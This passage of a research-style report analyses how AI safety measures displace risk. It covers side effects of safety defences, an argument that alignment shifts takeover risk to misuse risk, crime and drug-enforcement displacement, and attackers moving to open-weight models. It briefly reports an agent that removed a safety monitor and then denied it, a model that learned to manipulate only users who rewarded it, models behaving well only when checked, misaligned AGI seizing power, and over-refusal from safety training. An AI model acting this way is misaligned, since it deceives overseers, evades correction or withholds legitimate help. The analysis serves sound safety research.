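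A further 1,174 runs covered 16 languages. In eight of them, the index was lower when all ten characters were instructed than when none were, and in the other eight it was higher. When Fukui included intermediate numbers of instructed characters, the fall in the first group was statistically significant, but the rise in the second no longer was. Only the frequency of private thoughts clearly separated the groups, and it is debatable whether a character who thinks privately during coercion is doing any harm.

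Fukui also reports that "dissociation", a supposed gap between what the characters say and what they do, increased in 15 of the 16 languages. This index adds private thoughts and protective remarks and subtracts sexual content, so it would also rise if an instruction worked and produced more protective remarks and less sexual content.

The Japanese reversal came from an exploratory study, and it did not recur in two other models. In those models, the index fell slightly in Japanese, by amounts that could be chance, and fell further in English. The instruction was always in English, so mixing languages may have caused the reversal. Fukui acknowledges this, along with the small number of runs per condition (10 to 15) and the reliance on keywords. The experiments are a good reason to test safety instructions in every language a product supports, but they are weak evidence that such instructions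 make matters worse.

### When a defence reduces other risks too

Fixing one misbehaviour often reduces others. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) applied six defences to each of three language models. Two defences targeted safety (harmful content and misuse), two targeted fairness and two targeted privacy. They measured each defended model on six scores outside the category its defence targeted. Excluding small changes from near-zero starting points, other risks rose significantly in 42 of 97 comparisons and fell significantly in 37.

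| Target of the defence | Other risks rose | Other risks fell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

Safety defences reduced other risks about twice as often as they increased them. When the team used preference training to make the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 safer, all six other scores improved. Leaks of memorised email addresses fell by 13% and agreement with stereotypes by 20%.

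These benefits may come partly from a general readiness to refuse. Two of the six scores measure how often the model refuses improper questions, and a model that declines to answer also can't reveal an email address or endorse a stereotype. Refusing improper requests is a real gain, but the same habit can lead a model to refuse legitimate ones. The totals for safety defences leave out excessive refusal because the team classed it as a safety risk and counted only changes in privacy and fairness.

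Harmful behaviour may also spread from one task to others. Fukui cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave harmfully in unrelated ways. Removing one harmful behaviour might improve a model's behaviour just as widely, but the experiment did not test this.

Meng and colleagues also examined 14 defended models that other developers had released. The balance was much worse in this group, with other risks rising in 41 comparisons and falling in eight. Their overall finding that most significant interactions are harmful rests largely on these models. The released models varied in their starting points and training, so they are less useful for comparing defences, but they are the ones people can download.

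Developers can sometimes redesign a defence to keep its benefit and remove the side effect. Meng's team identified neurons, the computing units inside a model, whose activity affected the target risk and another risk in opposite ways. They then repeated the defence training with those neurons' parameters frozen. In five cases this offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original standard. Where the figure exceeded 100%, the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method that keeps further training from weakening a model's ability to refuse, without making the model invent more facts.

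### Finding out whether an interaction helps or harms

A developer who only compares a model before and after a defence may attribute the effects of extra training to the defence. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), fine-tuning meant to improve models' abilities made them considerably more harmful, while training that rewarded answers a program could check left harmfulness about the same. The developer therefore needs a control, the same original model given a similar amount of unrelated training.

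Meng and colleagues built controls for four harmful interactions by training the original models on school mathematics. One fairness defence had raised compliance with harmful requests by 56%, but the mathematics training raised it by 20%, so about a third of the increase might have happened anyway. A privacy defence had raised compliance by 35%, but its control lowered it by 6%, so comparing the model only before and after the defence understated the damage.

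The tests also have to include determined attacks, because direct requests alone can miss a harm. After one safety defence, a small Llama model complied with direct requests for private information 31% less often, but attempts to extract memorised email addresses succeeded 13% more often.

Repeating the test on the same two models doesn't show whether the defence would have the same effect if the developer trained the model again. Meng's team ran each comparison five times, but those runs varied only the random choices a model makes while writing an answer. A significant result therefore shows only that those two models differ. Training runs can vary a lot. When Waheed and colleagues poisoned six training examples, the attack's success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% across repetitions.

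Finally, the developer needs absolute numbers, because a relative change can look large when the starting figure is small. Suppose a defence reduces harmful answers from 20 to 10 per 1,000 requests and raises privacy leaks from 1 to 3. The defence prevents ten harmful answers for every two leaks it causes, even though leaks have tripled and harmful answers have only halved. The offset ratio is 0.2 if a leak does as much harm as a harmful answer, and 1 if it does five times as much.

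## Whether alignment trades takeover risk for misuse risk

An alignment technique can also raise a risk by working as intended, because a model that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to operators who want to hurt people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask how serious this problem would be with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that pursues goals and does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They assume that AGI could overpower humanity if it tried.

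### The argument and its earlier versions

The argument has five steps:

1. Power helps with almost any goal. An AGI whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended may therefore try to seize control from humans.
2. Alignment removes that motive by making the AGI pursue what its operators want.
3. Some operators want terrible things, such as ruling everyone else, and an AGI that could overpower humanity could do this for them.
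4. They couldn't use a misaligned AGI in this way, because they couldn't rely on it to follow their plan.
5. Alignment therefore reduces the risk of a takeover by AI and increases the risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

The causal test depends on step 4. If the same people could do as much harm with a misaligned system, alignment would not displace any risk.

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argued that AGI systems that always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks, mainly because of the power they would give those operators. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, made a similar argument about language agents, in which a language model does most of the reasoning and text files in ordinary language hold the agent's goals, beliefs and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed these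 agents as a way to make alignment easier. Yum accepts that they would help with alignment, but points out that anything that makes it easier to give an AI system goals also makes it easier to give it harmful ones. People who can't program would benefit most. Even a skilled organisation that wanted a biological weapon might be more willing to go ahead if it could read the agent's plans and check them for errors.

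Yum also suspects that language agents would do more harm than good. Some harms, such as extinction, are irreversible. Malicious groups can skip the testing and approval that slow a new medical system, and causing damage is generally easier than sustaining a benefit.

Kirk-Giannini's reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, objects to the comparison behind this conclusion. Yum weighs a list of good and bad uses of AI, but many of them, such as cancer detection and mass surveillance, would arrive without any progress on alignment. The list also leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. To show that alignment does net harm, Yum would have to show that it adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from misalignment (an offset ratio above 1).

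A simple calculation shows what that ratio depends on. Suppose a misaligned AGI would lead to a takeover with probability t, and an aligned one to a misuse catastrophe with probability m. If p is the probability that the AGI is aligned, then

total risk = (1 − p) × t + p × m.

Suppose an AI system is aligned with probability p, a misaligned system takes over with probability t, and an aligned system is misused with probability m. Raising p then reduces takeover risk in proportion to t and increases misuse risk in proportion to m. If t is 50% and m is 20%, raising p from 40% to 60% reduces takeover risk from 30% to 20% and increases misuse risk from 8% to 12%, so total risk falls from 38% to 32%. The offset ratio, which is the increase in misuse risk divided by the reduction in takeover risk, is 0.4 in this example. It always equals m/t, so alignment increases total risk only if m is greater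 than t.

Yum gives a reason to think that misuse might be the greater risk. Misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for instance by mistranslating a name, whereas a system built to serve destructive aims is almost always dangerous. But as Kirk-Giannini replies, people who fear a takeover are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals. Yum's examples of misalignment come from weak systems, while the examples of misuse include biological weapons. A fair comparison of takeover risk and misuse risk has to assume equally capable systems.

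### Would a misaligned AGI seize power?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two objections to step 1. The philosopher Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to get it has downsides. The second objection is that an AGI might do better with methods specific to its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a takeover would have few downsides for a sufficiently superior AGI. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, so more power would always be useful. And an AGI that acts fast enough could use task-specific methods and seek power as well, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less urgent ways.

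The other objection is that training may produce an AI with no overall goal, only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AGI would probably be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and that a planner would see the value of power. Even if the AGI couldn't plan, training would keep the habits that prove useful, and seeking power could be one of them.

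These replies make a takeover believable but don't show how likely it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that the argument needs extensive empirical evidence to establish it. They also concede that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if it ran on habits or had a closed-ended goal, such as having fun tonight. Developers may therefore be able to reduce t without making AGI more obedient.

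### Does alignment have to mean obedience to bad people?

Friederich supports steps 2 and 3 by defining a completely aligned AGI as one that tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this definition isn't enough to support them, because it leaves open whose goals the system should share. An AGI aligned with one company might sacrifice everyone else's interests, but one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would have no outsiders whose interests it could sacrifice.

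Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might share human goals closely enough not to seize power, yet be too unreliable for someone to use it to conquer a country. Another might obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still take over later.

The last complication is that operators' goals change over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AGI statically aligned if it shares its operators' present goals but won't necessarily follow when those goals change, and dynamically aligned if it keeps up with every change. Dynamic alignment allows longer and more elaborate misuse, while a statically aligned system can become misaligned because people change their minds. It is unclear which kind current training produces, since training a model to follow any instruction looks dynamic but training it on a fixed set of human ratings looks static.

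For these reasons they reject the idea of an inescapable dilemma. How much misuse risk alignment adds is an empirical question, because it depends on the technique, who can use it and the society around it. But they are less optimistic about avoiding the dilemma in practice than in principle, because even if a developer aligns a model with everyone's interests, the next person with enough access can retrain it to serve their own.

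Giving only responsible people access would weaken step 3. Yum doubts that this would work for long, because hackers steal software, and people who pass screening may have lied or may later become corrupt. These are good reasons to expect some misuse, but they don't show that restrictions fail to reduce it.

### Which techniques would help a malicious operator?

Users often bypass a model's refusals, but that alone doesn't show that alignment makes misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore ask what each alignment technique would add to a malicious person's abilities.

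| Technique | Intended effect | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training for helpfulness and honesty | The model follows instructions and gives accurate answers | Increases it |
| Feedback training for harmlessness | The model refuses dangerous requests | Reduces it, but people can evade or remove the refusals |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest | Increases it, for anyone who can reach the model's internals |
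| Corrigibility | People can correct the system's goals | Increases it, since they can also substitute bad goals |
| Robustness | Behaviour stays stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct increase, and possibly a reduction |

Developers use feedback training both to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that had not been trained to be helpful and honest would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything. Feedback training can also be used for any goal. Bai and colleagues developed constitutional AI, a version in which a model does the rating, and acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

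How much a technique helps someone misuse a model depends on their access to it. An ordinary user can only try to get past the model's refusals with prompts. If the developer lets a customer fine-tune the model, the customer can change its behaviour, and a small amount of fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only its developer has unless someone steals or publishes the weights. Developers are therefore in the best position to misuse an AGI, and a government or criminal group could force them to.

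Robustness looks better because it stabilises a model's behaviour without giving anyone a new way to choose that behaviour. If it worked well enough, users could no longer persuade a model to abandon its refusals. But it would preserve bad goals equally well, so a developer might find mistakes harder to correct.

This assessment covers only a few techniques, and it mostly compares a trained model with an untrained one. The untrained model is the wrong baseline for judging safety research, because companies also train models to obey for commercial reasons. Much of the obedience that helps malicious users would exist without safety research, so alignment researchers deserve neither blame for the misuse risk it adds nor credit for the takeover risk it removes.

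Alignment research is more likely to add reliability in high-stakes situations that customers seldom encounter. Someone planning a single attack may gain little from this, since a model that usually obeys is good enough. Someone trying to subdue a country over several years would gain more, because one act of disobedience could ruin the plan. The extra misuse may therefore be concentrated in the largest and most elaborate schemes.

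### Obedience and obedience with limits

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that an AGI with its own aim of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the person trying to misuse it. This distinguishes a purely obedient system, which does whatever its operator orders, from one with value-limited obedience, which follows orders only as far as its values allow and would refuse to help with a massacre no matter who asked.

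An AI system that obeys orders only within the limits of its values protects against malicious users, but someone must choose those values, and training may instil them imperfectly. If the system also resists attempts to change its values, a mistake becomes very hard to correct, and the takeover risk returns. Developers can try to avoid this by building a system that may refuse an order but never resists being shut down or retrained. Such a system would decline to help with a coup, but its developers, or anyone who stole the weights, could still misuse it by training the refusal away.

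Current practice at two leading companies lies somewhere in this middle ground. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously, because otherwise OpenAI would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. It updated the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where instructions run out while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both sets of constraints.

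Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version of the spec. Under a new section, the model should support correction and shutdown. When a user is about to make a mistake, the model should warn them but not substitute its own judgement. The model is therefore designed to obey within limits that OpenAI controls, which protects more against misuse by users than against misuse by OpenAI itself.

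The limits are also not fully reliable yet. OpenAI admits that its models do not completely follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Anthropic gives its models' values a larger role. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, and Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. This refusal therefore limits the developer too, but only as long as the developer keeps it in place. Claude is also supposed not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and this generally takes priority over its other ethical values. Anthropic says that the constitution covers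 its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer. They worry that a model with long-term goals may decide to subvert human control for the greater good, while a model that only follows its current instructions would have no such motive. That is a risk of some value-limited designs, but a model can refuse a request without having a long-term goal. For example, it can decline to help make a biological weapon without trying to rid the world of them. The danger is greater when developers train a model to bring about good outcomes than when they train it to avoid certain acts.

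### Reducing both risks, and measuring the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want researchers to abandon alignment. They write that it could be worthwhile even if it always increased misuse risk, provided it reduced takeover risk enough. They propose a research programme called worst-case AI safety, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a system does. They see promise in robustness and in AI control, which aims to keep people safe even when a model tries to subvert its safeguards. The programme has a commercial weakness, since customers pay for systems they can direct precisely.

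They also want alignment papers to briefly assess whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. Safety tests before release should cover misuse by the developer and by anyone who steals the model, as well as by users.

In their view, many social measures could reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between companies, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and setting clear liability for harm. Misuse depends heavily on who has access and how others monitor them, so governments can do more about it than about a sudden takeover by an AGI already stronger than they are. In the calculation above, such measures reduce m and so make alignment more valuable. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it gives malicious people full access but also supports independent safety research and keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few.

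Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not quantify the trade-off. To start measuring it, researchers could train several versions of one model that differ only in the alignment technique. Testers posing as malicious operators would then attempt the same harmful tasks with each version, some with ordinary user access and others with permission to retrain the model. A separate test would measure how often each version took unauthorised actions while working for honest operators.

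The comparison should include a copy with ordinary commercial training. Suppose testers complete 10% of the harmful tasks with the untrained model, 30% with the commercial one and 33% with the commercial one plus the new technique. The technique accounts for only 3 of the 23 percentage points gained over the untrained model.

Estimating m from these results would also require evidence about how many people would attempt a catastrophe, how much access they would have and how often other defences would stop them. Estimating t is harder still, because researchers would have to extrapolate from the behaviour of weaker systems. Choosing between techniques requires less evidence. If two techniques prevent unauthorised actions equally well, but one adds 3 points to the testers' success and the other adds 15, a developer can prefer the first without knowing either probability.

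## What crime and drug enforcement show about displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades and have ways of measuring it. They usually find less of it than people expect, but there are some large exceptions in drug enforcement. Comparing these exceptions with the usual cases helps show when people who can't misuse one AI model are likely to turn to another.

### Why criminologists expected offenders to go elsewhere

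Most theories of crime used to attribute it to the offender's character and upbringing. Clarke and Weisburd explain in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that these theories made displacement look inevitable. If motivation alone determines how many burglaries someone commits, a better lock can change only which houses they choose.

Researchers distinguish five forms of displacement, which Reppetto first described in 1976. If police patrol a housing estate every evening to stop burglaries, the burglars could move to another estate (place), come in the afternoon (time), break into shops instead of homes (target), climb in from back gardens where the patrol can't see them (method) or take up cheque fraud (type of offence). Barr and Pease later added a sixth form, in which other people take over. If police arrest a drug dealer, a rival may serve the same customers.

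Newer theories predict less displacement. In routine activity theory, a crime needs a willing offender, a suitable target and no one to protect it, so removing targets reduces crime. In rational choice theory, offenders switch to another crime only if it offers roughly the same benefits without much more effort or risk.

The evidence supports the newer theories. When Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, presumably because a thief without a helmet stood out, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars and bicycles didn't offer the same thrill, and that cars were harder to steal. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Even a very strong motive doesn't guarantee displacement. After the domestic gas supply in England and Wales stopped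 being poisonous, suicides by gas ended without a substantial shift to other methods.

### How benefits spread

Clarke and Weisburd give two reasons for diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces crime beyond the places, times, people or offences it targets.

One is deterrence, which occurs when offenders overestimate their chances of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Local children knew that the cameras had led to arrests, but they didn't know which buses had them.

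The other is discouragement, when a crime no longer seems worth the effort. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking in to empty coin-operated gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglaries fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins.

Diffusion can mislead an evaluator. After cameras were installed in some London Underground stations, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations. Anyone who used those nearby stations as a comparison group would have underestimated the cameras' effect.

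### Measuring displacement with three areas

To measure displacement between places, researchers count crimes in the target area, in a buffer area around it where displaced crime would probably go, and in a similar control area too far away for the measure to affect. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the counts into a weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

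WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, with 0 for before the measure and 1 for after. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 100 | 70 |
| Buffer (B) | 50 | 59 |
| Control (C) | 200 | 200 |

The top of the fraction is 59/200 − 50/200 = 0.045, and the bottom is 70/200 − 100/200 = −0.15, so the WDQ is −0.3. The nine extra crimes in the buffer cancel 30% of the 30 crimes prevented in the target area. If crime moved only to the buffer, the offset ratio is 0.3, which is the WDQ without the minus sign. A positive WDQ indicates diffusion, and one below −1 indicates that the measure did net harm. These readings apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control.

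The WDQ depends heavily on the control area. If crimes there had fallen from 200 to 180, we would expect 90 crimes in the target area and 45 in the buffer without any measure. The same observed counts in the target and buffer would then mean that the measure prevented 20 crimes and displaced 14, for a WDQ of −0.7.

Cahill (2011) notes in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* that the weighted displacement quotient was meant to reveal possible displacement, not measure its exact size. Cahill used it to study the rebuilding of public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, with one buffer extending 1,000 feet from each site and a second covering the next 1,000 feet. The results were mixed in Milwaukee and consistently indicated diffusion in Washington. But Washington's housing authority had scattered the former residents across the city, so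 any crime that moved with them would have fallen outside both buffers.

### What the evaluations found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement or diffusion. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks these checks down by type.

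| What could change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall, but only because the total includes checks for effects in nearby places. In the other 300 checks, researchers observed displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17% of the time.

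These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement between places with the gain in the target area, displacement was smaller on average, so the measures still reduced crime overall. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the percentages only as a general guide. Many evaluations had weak designs, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data.

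Later meta-analyses, which pool the effects measured in many studies, reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues found in 2011 that policing focused on small areas was at least as likely to spread benefits as to displace crime. Braga and colleagues found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits from policing crime hot spots. An analysis of measures covering larger areas found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Some of the same studies appear in several reviews, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

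Most of this research looked for displacement only just outside the target area and only for a short time. Pease pointed out that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, normal variation in crime rates would hide even total displacement.

In a Jersey City experiment, researchers tested directly for displacement by observing street markets for drugs and prostitution and the areas around them. The benefits of policing spread to nearby areas, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Weisburd*. Offenders told interviewers that one reason they did not move was that other offenders controlled the alternative sites.

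### Coca growing in the Andes

The best-known example of large displacement is the cultivation of coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Researchers call it the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. *Los efectos globo en los cultivos de coca en la Región Andina* (Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, 2016) compares the three main producing countries. Between 1990 and 2000, the area under coca in Peru and Bolivia fell from 171,600 hectares to 58,000, while in Colombia it rose from 40,100 to 163,300. The three-country total rose slightly, from 211,700 to 221,300.

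Colombia's increase was 1.08 times the fall elsewhere, but that figure is not an offset ratio, because Colombia would probably have grown more coca anyway. Guerrillas and paramilitaries took over much of the trade after the large cartels collapsed, and used it to pay for their war. Farmers whose coffee no longer made enough money also turned to coca. But a US-sponsored campaign against drug flights also helped push cultivation from Peru to Colombia, so enforcement caused part of the move.

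Displacement was less complete in the next decade. Colombia stepped up enforcement, and some cultivation shifted back to Peru and Bolivia, but total cultivation across the three countries fell to 158,000 hectares by 2010. *Is there a balloon effect?* examined 1,116 Colombian municipalities between 2001 and 2010 and found no evidence that forced eradication moved coca from one municipality to another. Coca could still have moved across a border, just as polluting industry may move when only some countries tax carbon.

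The balloon effect can occur without any farmer emigrating, because buyers who still want coca can pay other farmers to plant it. It is therefore an example of Barr and Pease's sixth form of displacement.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a painkiller that slowly releases oxycodone, an opioid. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, switched to a version much harder to crush, and misuse of OxyContin fell.

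Heroin deaths began to climb the month after OxyContin was reformulated and quadrupled within four years. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found the sharpest increase in states with both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market. In other states, the growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids appeared to slow. Nationally, they found no reduction in combined deaths and concluded that one heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented, an offset ratio of about 1. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* likewise reports that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

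The long-term effects may have been much worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) argues that the new customers caused the illegal market to grow and change. Suppliers began mixing in fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, and deaths involving cocaine rose too. The paper estimates that the reformulation raised the overall rate of fatal overdoses by 14% in 2013 and by more than 100% in 2017. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating to a country with no OxyContin misuse. But if it is even roughly right, the offset ratio was well above 1, and an evaluation that ended in 2013 would have missed most of the harm.

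*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) disputes the link with heroin. Records of every oxycodone sale showed that OxyContin accounted for only 3% of oxycodone pills, or about 20% of the market by strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that people could still crush. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, generics replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in areas that had used a lot of generic oxycodone, not in those that had used a lot of OxyContin. When Zhang and Guth left out generics, they got the same results as the earlier studies.

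Their data are more detailed, but their account does not easily explain why the national trend in heroin deaths changed within a month of the reformulation. Powell and Pacula had controlled for painkiller misuse in general, and OxyContin misuse still predicted the rise in deaths, but this is only a partial answer because they did not measure generic oxycodone separately. Researchers therefore still dispute whether the reformulation caused the heroin epidemic. All three teams found that users switched to other drugs, and none found that the reformulation reduced overdose deaths nationally.

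### When displacement is large

The cases above suggest four conditions for large displacement:

1. **A close substitute exists.** Generic oxycodone contained the same drug as OxyContin, whereas a bicycle is a poor replacement for a motorcycle.
2. **Demand persists.** People dependent on opioids still need them, and cocaine buyers don't care which country grew the coca. A casual shoplifter can simply stop.
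3. **Switching is cheap.** Heroin was inexpensive, and in some places dealers delivered it. The dealers in Jersey City would have had to enter a rival's territory.
4. **The substitute is more harmful.** Fentanyl made the illegal supply much deadlier.

The first three conditions resemble the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's own predictors, which are opportunity, motivation and familiarity with the alternatives. They affect how many people switch, while the fourth affects how much harm each switch does. If people replace a share s of the harmful acts that a measure blocks, and each replacement does h times as much harm, then

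offset ratio = s × h.

A low rate of switching can therefore still cancel the benefit. In a survey of 244 people who entered treatment for OxyContin abuse after the reformulation, about a third said they had switched to other drugs, and about 70% of those, or 23% of the whole group, had switched to heroin. Even if everyone else had stopped using drugs, the reformulation would have done net harm to this group if heroin was more than about 4.3 times as dangerous for them as OxyContin.

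### How far the comparison holds for AI

Easy switching is the condition for displacement that applies most clearly to people who misuse AI models. Offenders usually stay near places they know, so displacement between places weakens with distance. Someone misusing an AI model may only need to download another one, their skill at writing prompts carries over, and switching doesn't risk conflict with a rival gang. Some people will not know how to run an open-weight model, but a more skilled person can set one up for them.

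The other conditions depend on the user and the task. An open-weight model is a close substitute unless the task needs abilities that only the best closed models have. A fraud gang has a lasting motive, while someone testing a chatbot out of curiosity may give up after one refusal. Switching models could reduce the harm, because a weaker model may produce a less effective attack, or increase it, because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer or close the user's account. We should therefore expect different offset ratios for different kinds of misuse, and neither the 26% from crime prevention nor the OxyContin figures can replace evidence about actual attackers.

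Some safeguards are also more likely than others to spread their benefits. A refusal is like a visible lock, since users learn about it immediately and can easily try another model. Monitoring that sometimes leads to a closed account or an arrest is more like the cameras on the buses, because people who don't know which companies monitor their users may behave cautiously with all of them.

The comparison is weaker for a model that adapts through training. Burglars give up because they are tired, afraid or unaware of other opportunities, but a training algorithm keeps trying answers and reinforcing those that score well. Uncertainty about when a fault will be penalised adds no deterrence either. If a developer penalises the fault in only two of every 80 attempts, the average penalty is a fortieth of the full one. If the model can tell which attempts carry the penalty, it can learn to behave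 well only in those. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their model learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded it.

The old view that blocked offenders always find another outlet fits AI training better than burglary, because the pressure to score well remains after the developer blocks one route. But just as a thief may find a job, a model may be able to score well by doing the task properly, as happened in the rerun of Wen's reading experiment. Displacement is more likely when doing the task properly is too difficult for the model or earns less reward.

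Developers have a better control than criminologists, because they can compare a model with a second copy of itself, rather than one neighbourhood with a similar one. But errors are harder to count than burglaries. Victims usually notice a burglary however the burglar got in, so displaced burglaries can still appear in police records, but nobody records the errors that raters miss.

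## Misuse safeguards and the move to open-weight models

A closed model's refusal to help with an attack prevents the attack only if the attacker can't get adequate help from a model without effective safeguards, most obviously an open-weight model.

### A formula for substitution

The earlier formula, offset ratio = s × h, applies here if all the blocked attackers would have done equal harm with the closed model. Here s is the share of them who switch, and h is the effectiveness of the substitute, meaning the average harm switchers do with it divided by the harm they would have done with the closed model. Switchers who fail count as doing no harm. In the earlier malware example, s was 0.4 and h was 0.625, because 25 of the 40 people who switched succeeded.

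Suppose 60% of blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model that is half as effective. The offset ratio is 0.3, so the safeguard keeps 70% of its gross benefit. If open-weight models improve until the substitute is 90% as effective, the ratio rises to 0.54 even if no more attackers switch. More attackers probably would switch to a better substitute, and if 80% did, the ratio would be 0.72.

Attackers differ greatly in how much harm they can do, and the most dangerous ones are probably also the most willing and able to switch to open-weight models. A count that treats all attackers alike can therefore be badly misleading, as in this invented case.

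| | Novices | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number blocked | 90 | 10 |
| Harm each would have done | 1 | 20 |
| Share who switch | 20% | 90% |
| Effectiveness of the substitute | 50% | 90% |
| Total harm blocked | 90 | 200 |
| Harm displaced | 9 | 162 |

The safeguard blocked 290 units of harm, and 171 of them returned through open-weight models, so the true ratio is 0.59. Only 27 of the 100 people switch to those models, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.17 when applied to the group as a whole. It has to be applied to each kind of attacker separately, with the results weighted by harm.

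### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on effectiveness comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short tasks that each test a particular skill, and simulated networks where they must carry out a long attack unaided. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

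The leading open-weight model in those tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately tested the model's general abilities as well as its hacking in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports where the research group Epoch AI placed it on its index of hacking ability.

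| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General abilities | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking overall | 6–7 months |

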